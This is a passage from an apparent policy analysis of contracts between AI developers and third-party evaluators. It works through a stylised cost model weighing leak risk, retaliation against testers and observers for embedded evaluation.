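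The example uses one number for two hazards, how much could leak and how much a weak report could hide. These often rise together, but a public model has few secrets left to leak, while a danger in it can reach millions of users. The basic contract works well for public models because testers can usually publish their results anyway. But if the developer bans testers' accounts or threatens to sue them, the public loses more than the table suggests, so even this simple case needs a promise not to retaliate.

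The result for embedded evaluation is the most fragile. Suppose that employees speak less freely in front of observers, and that this costs the public 1 more per unit of hazard. The threshold for leak controls rises from 7.5 to 10, which is still below embedded evaluation's hazard of 12. If the controls also cost 1 more per unit, because the company needs more observers to follow evaluators who can go almost anywhere, the threshold rises to 15. Embedded evaluation would then cost 104 with both packages and 98 with the evaluator's rights alone, so the developer should drop the observers and accept a greater risk of leaks.
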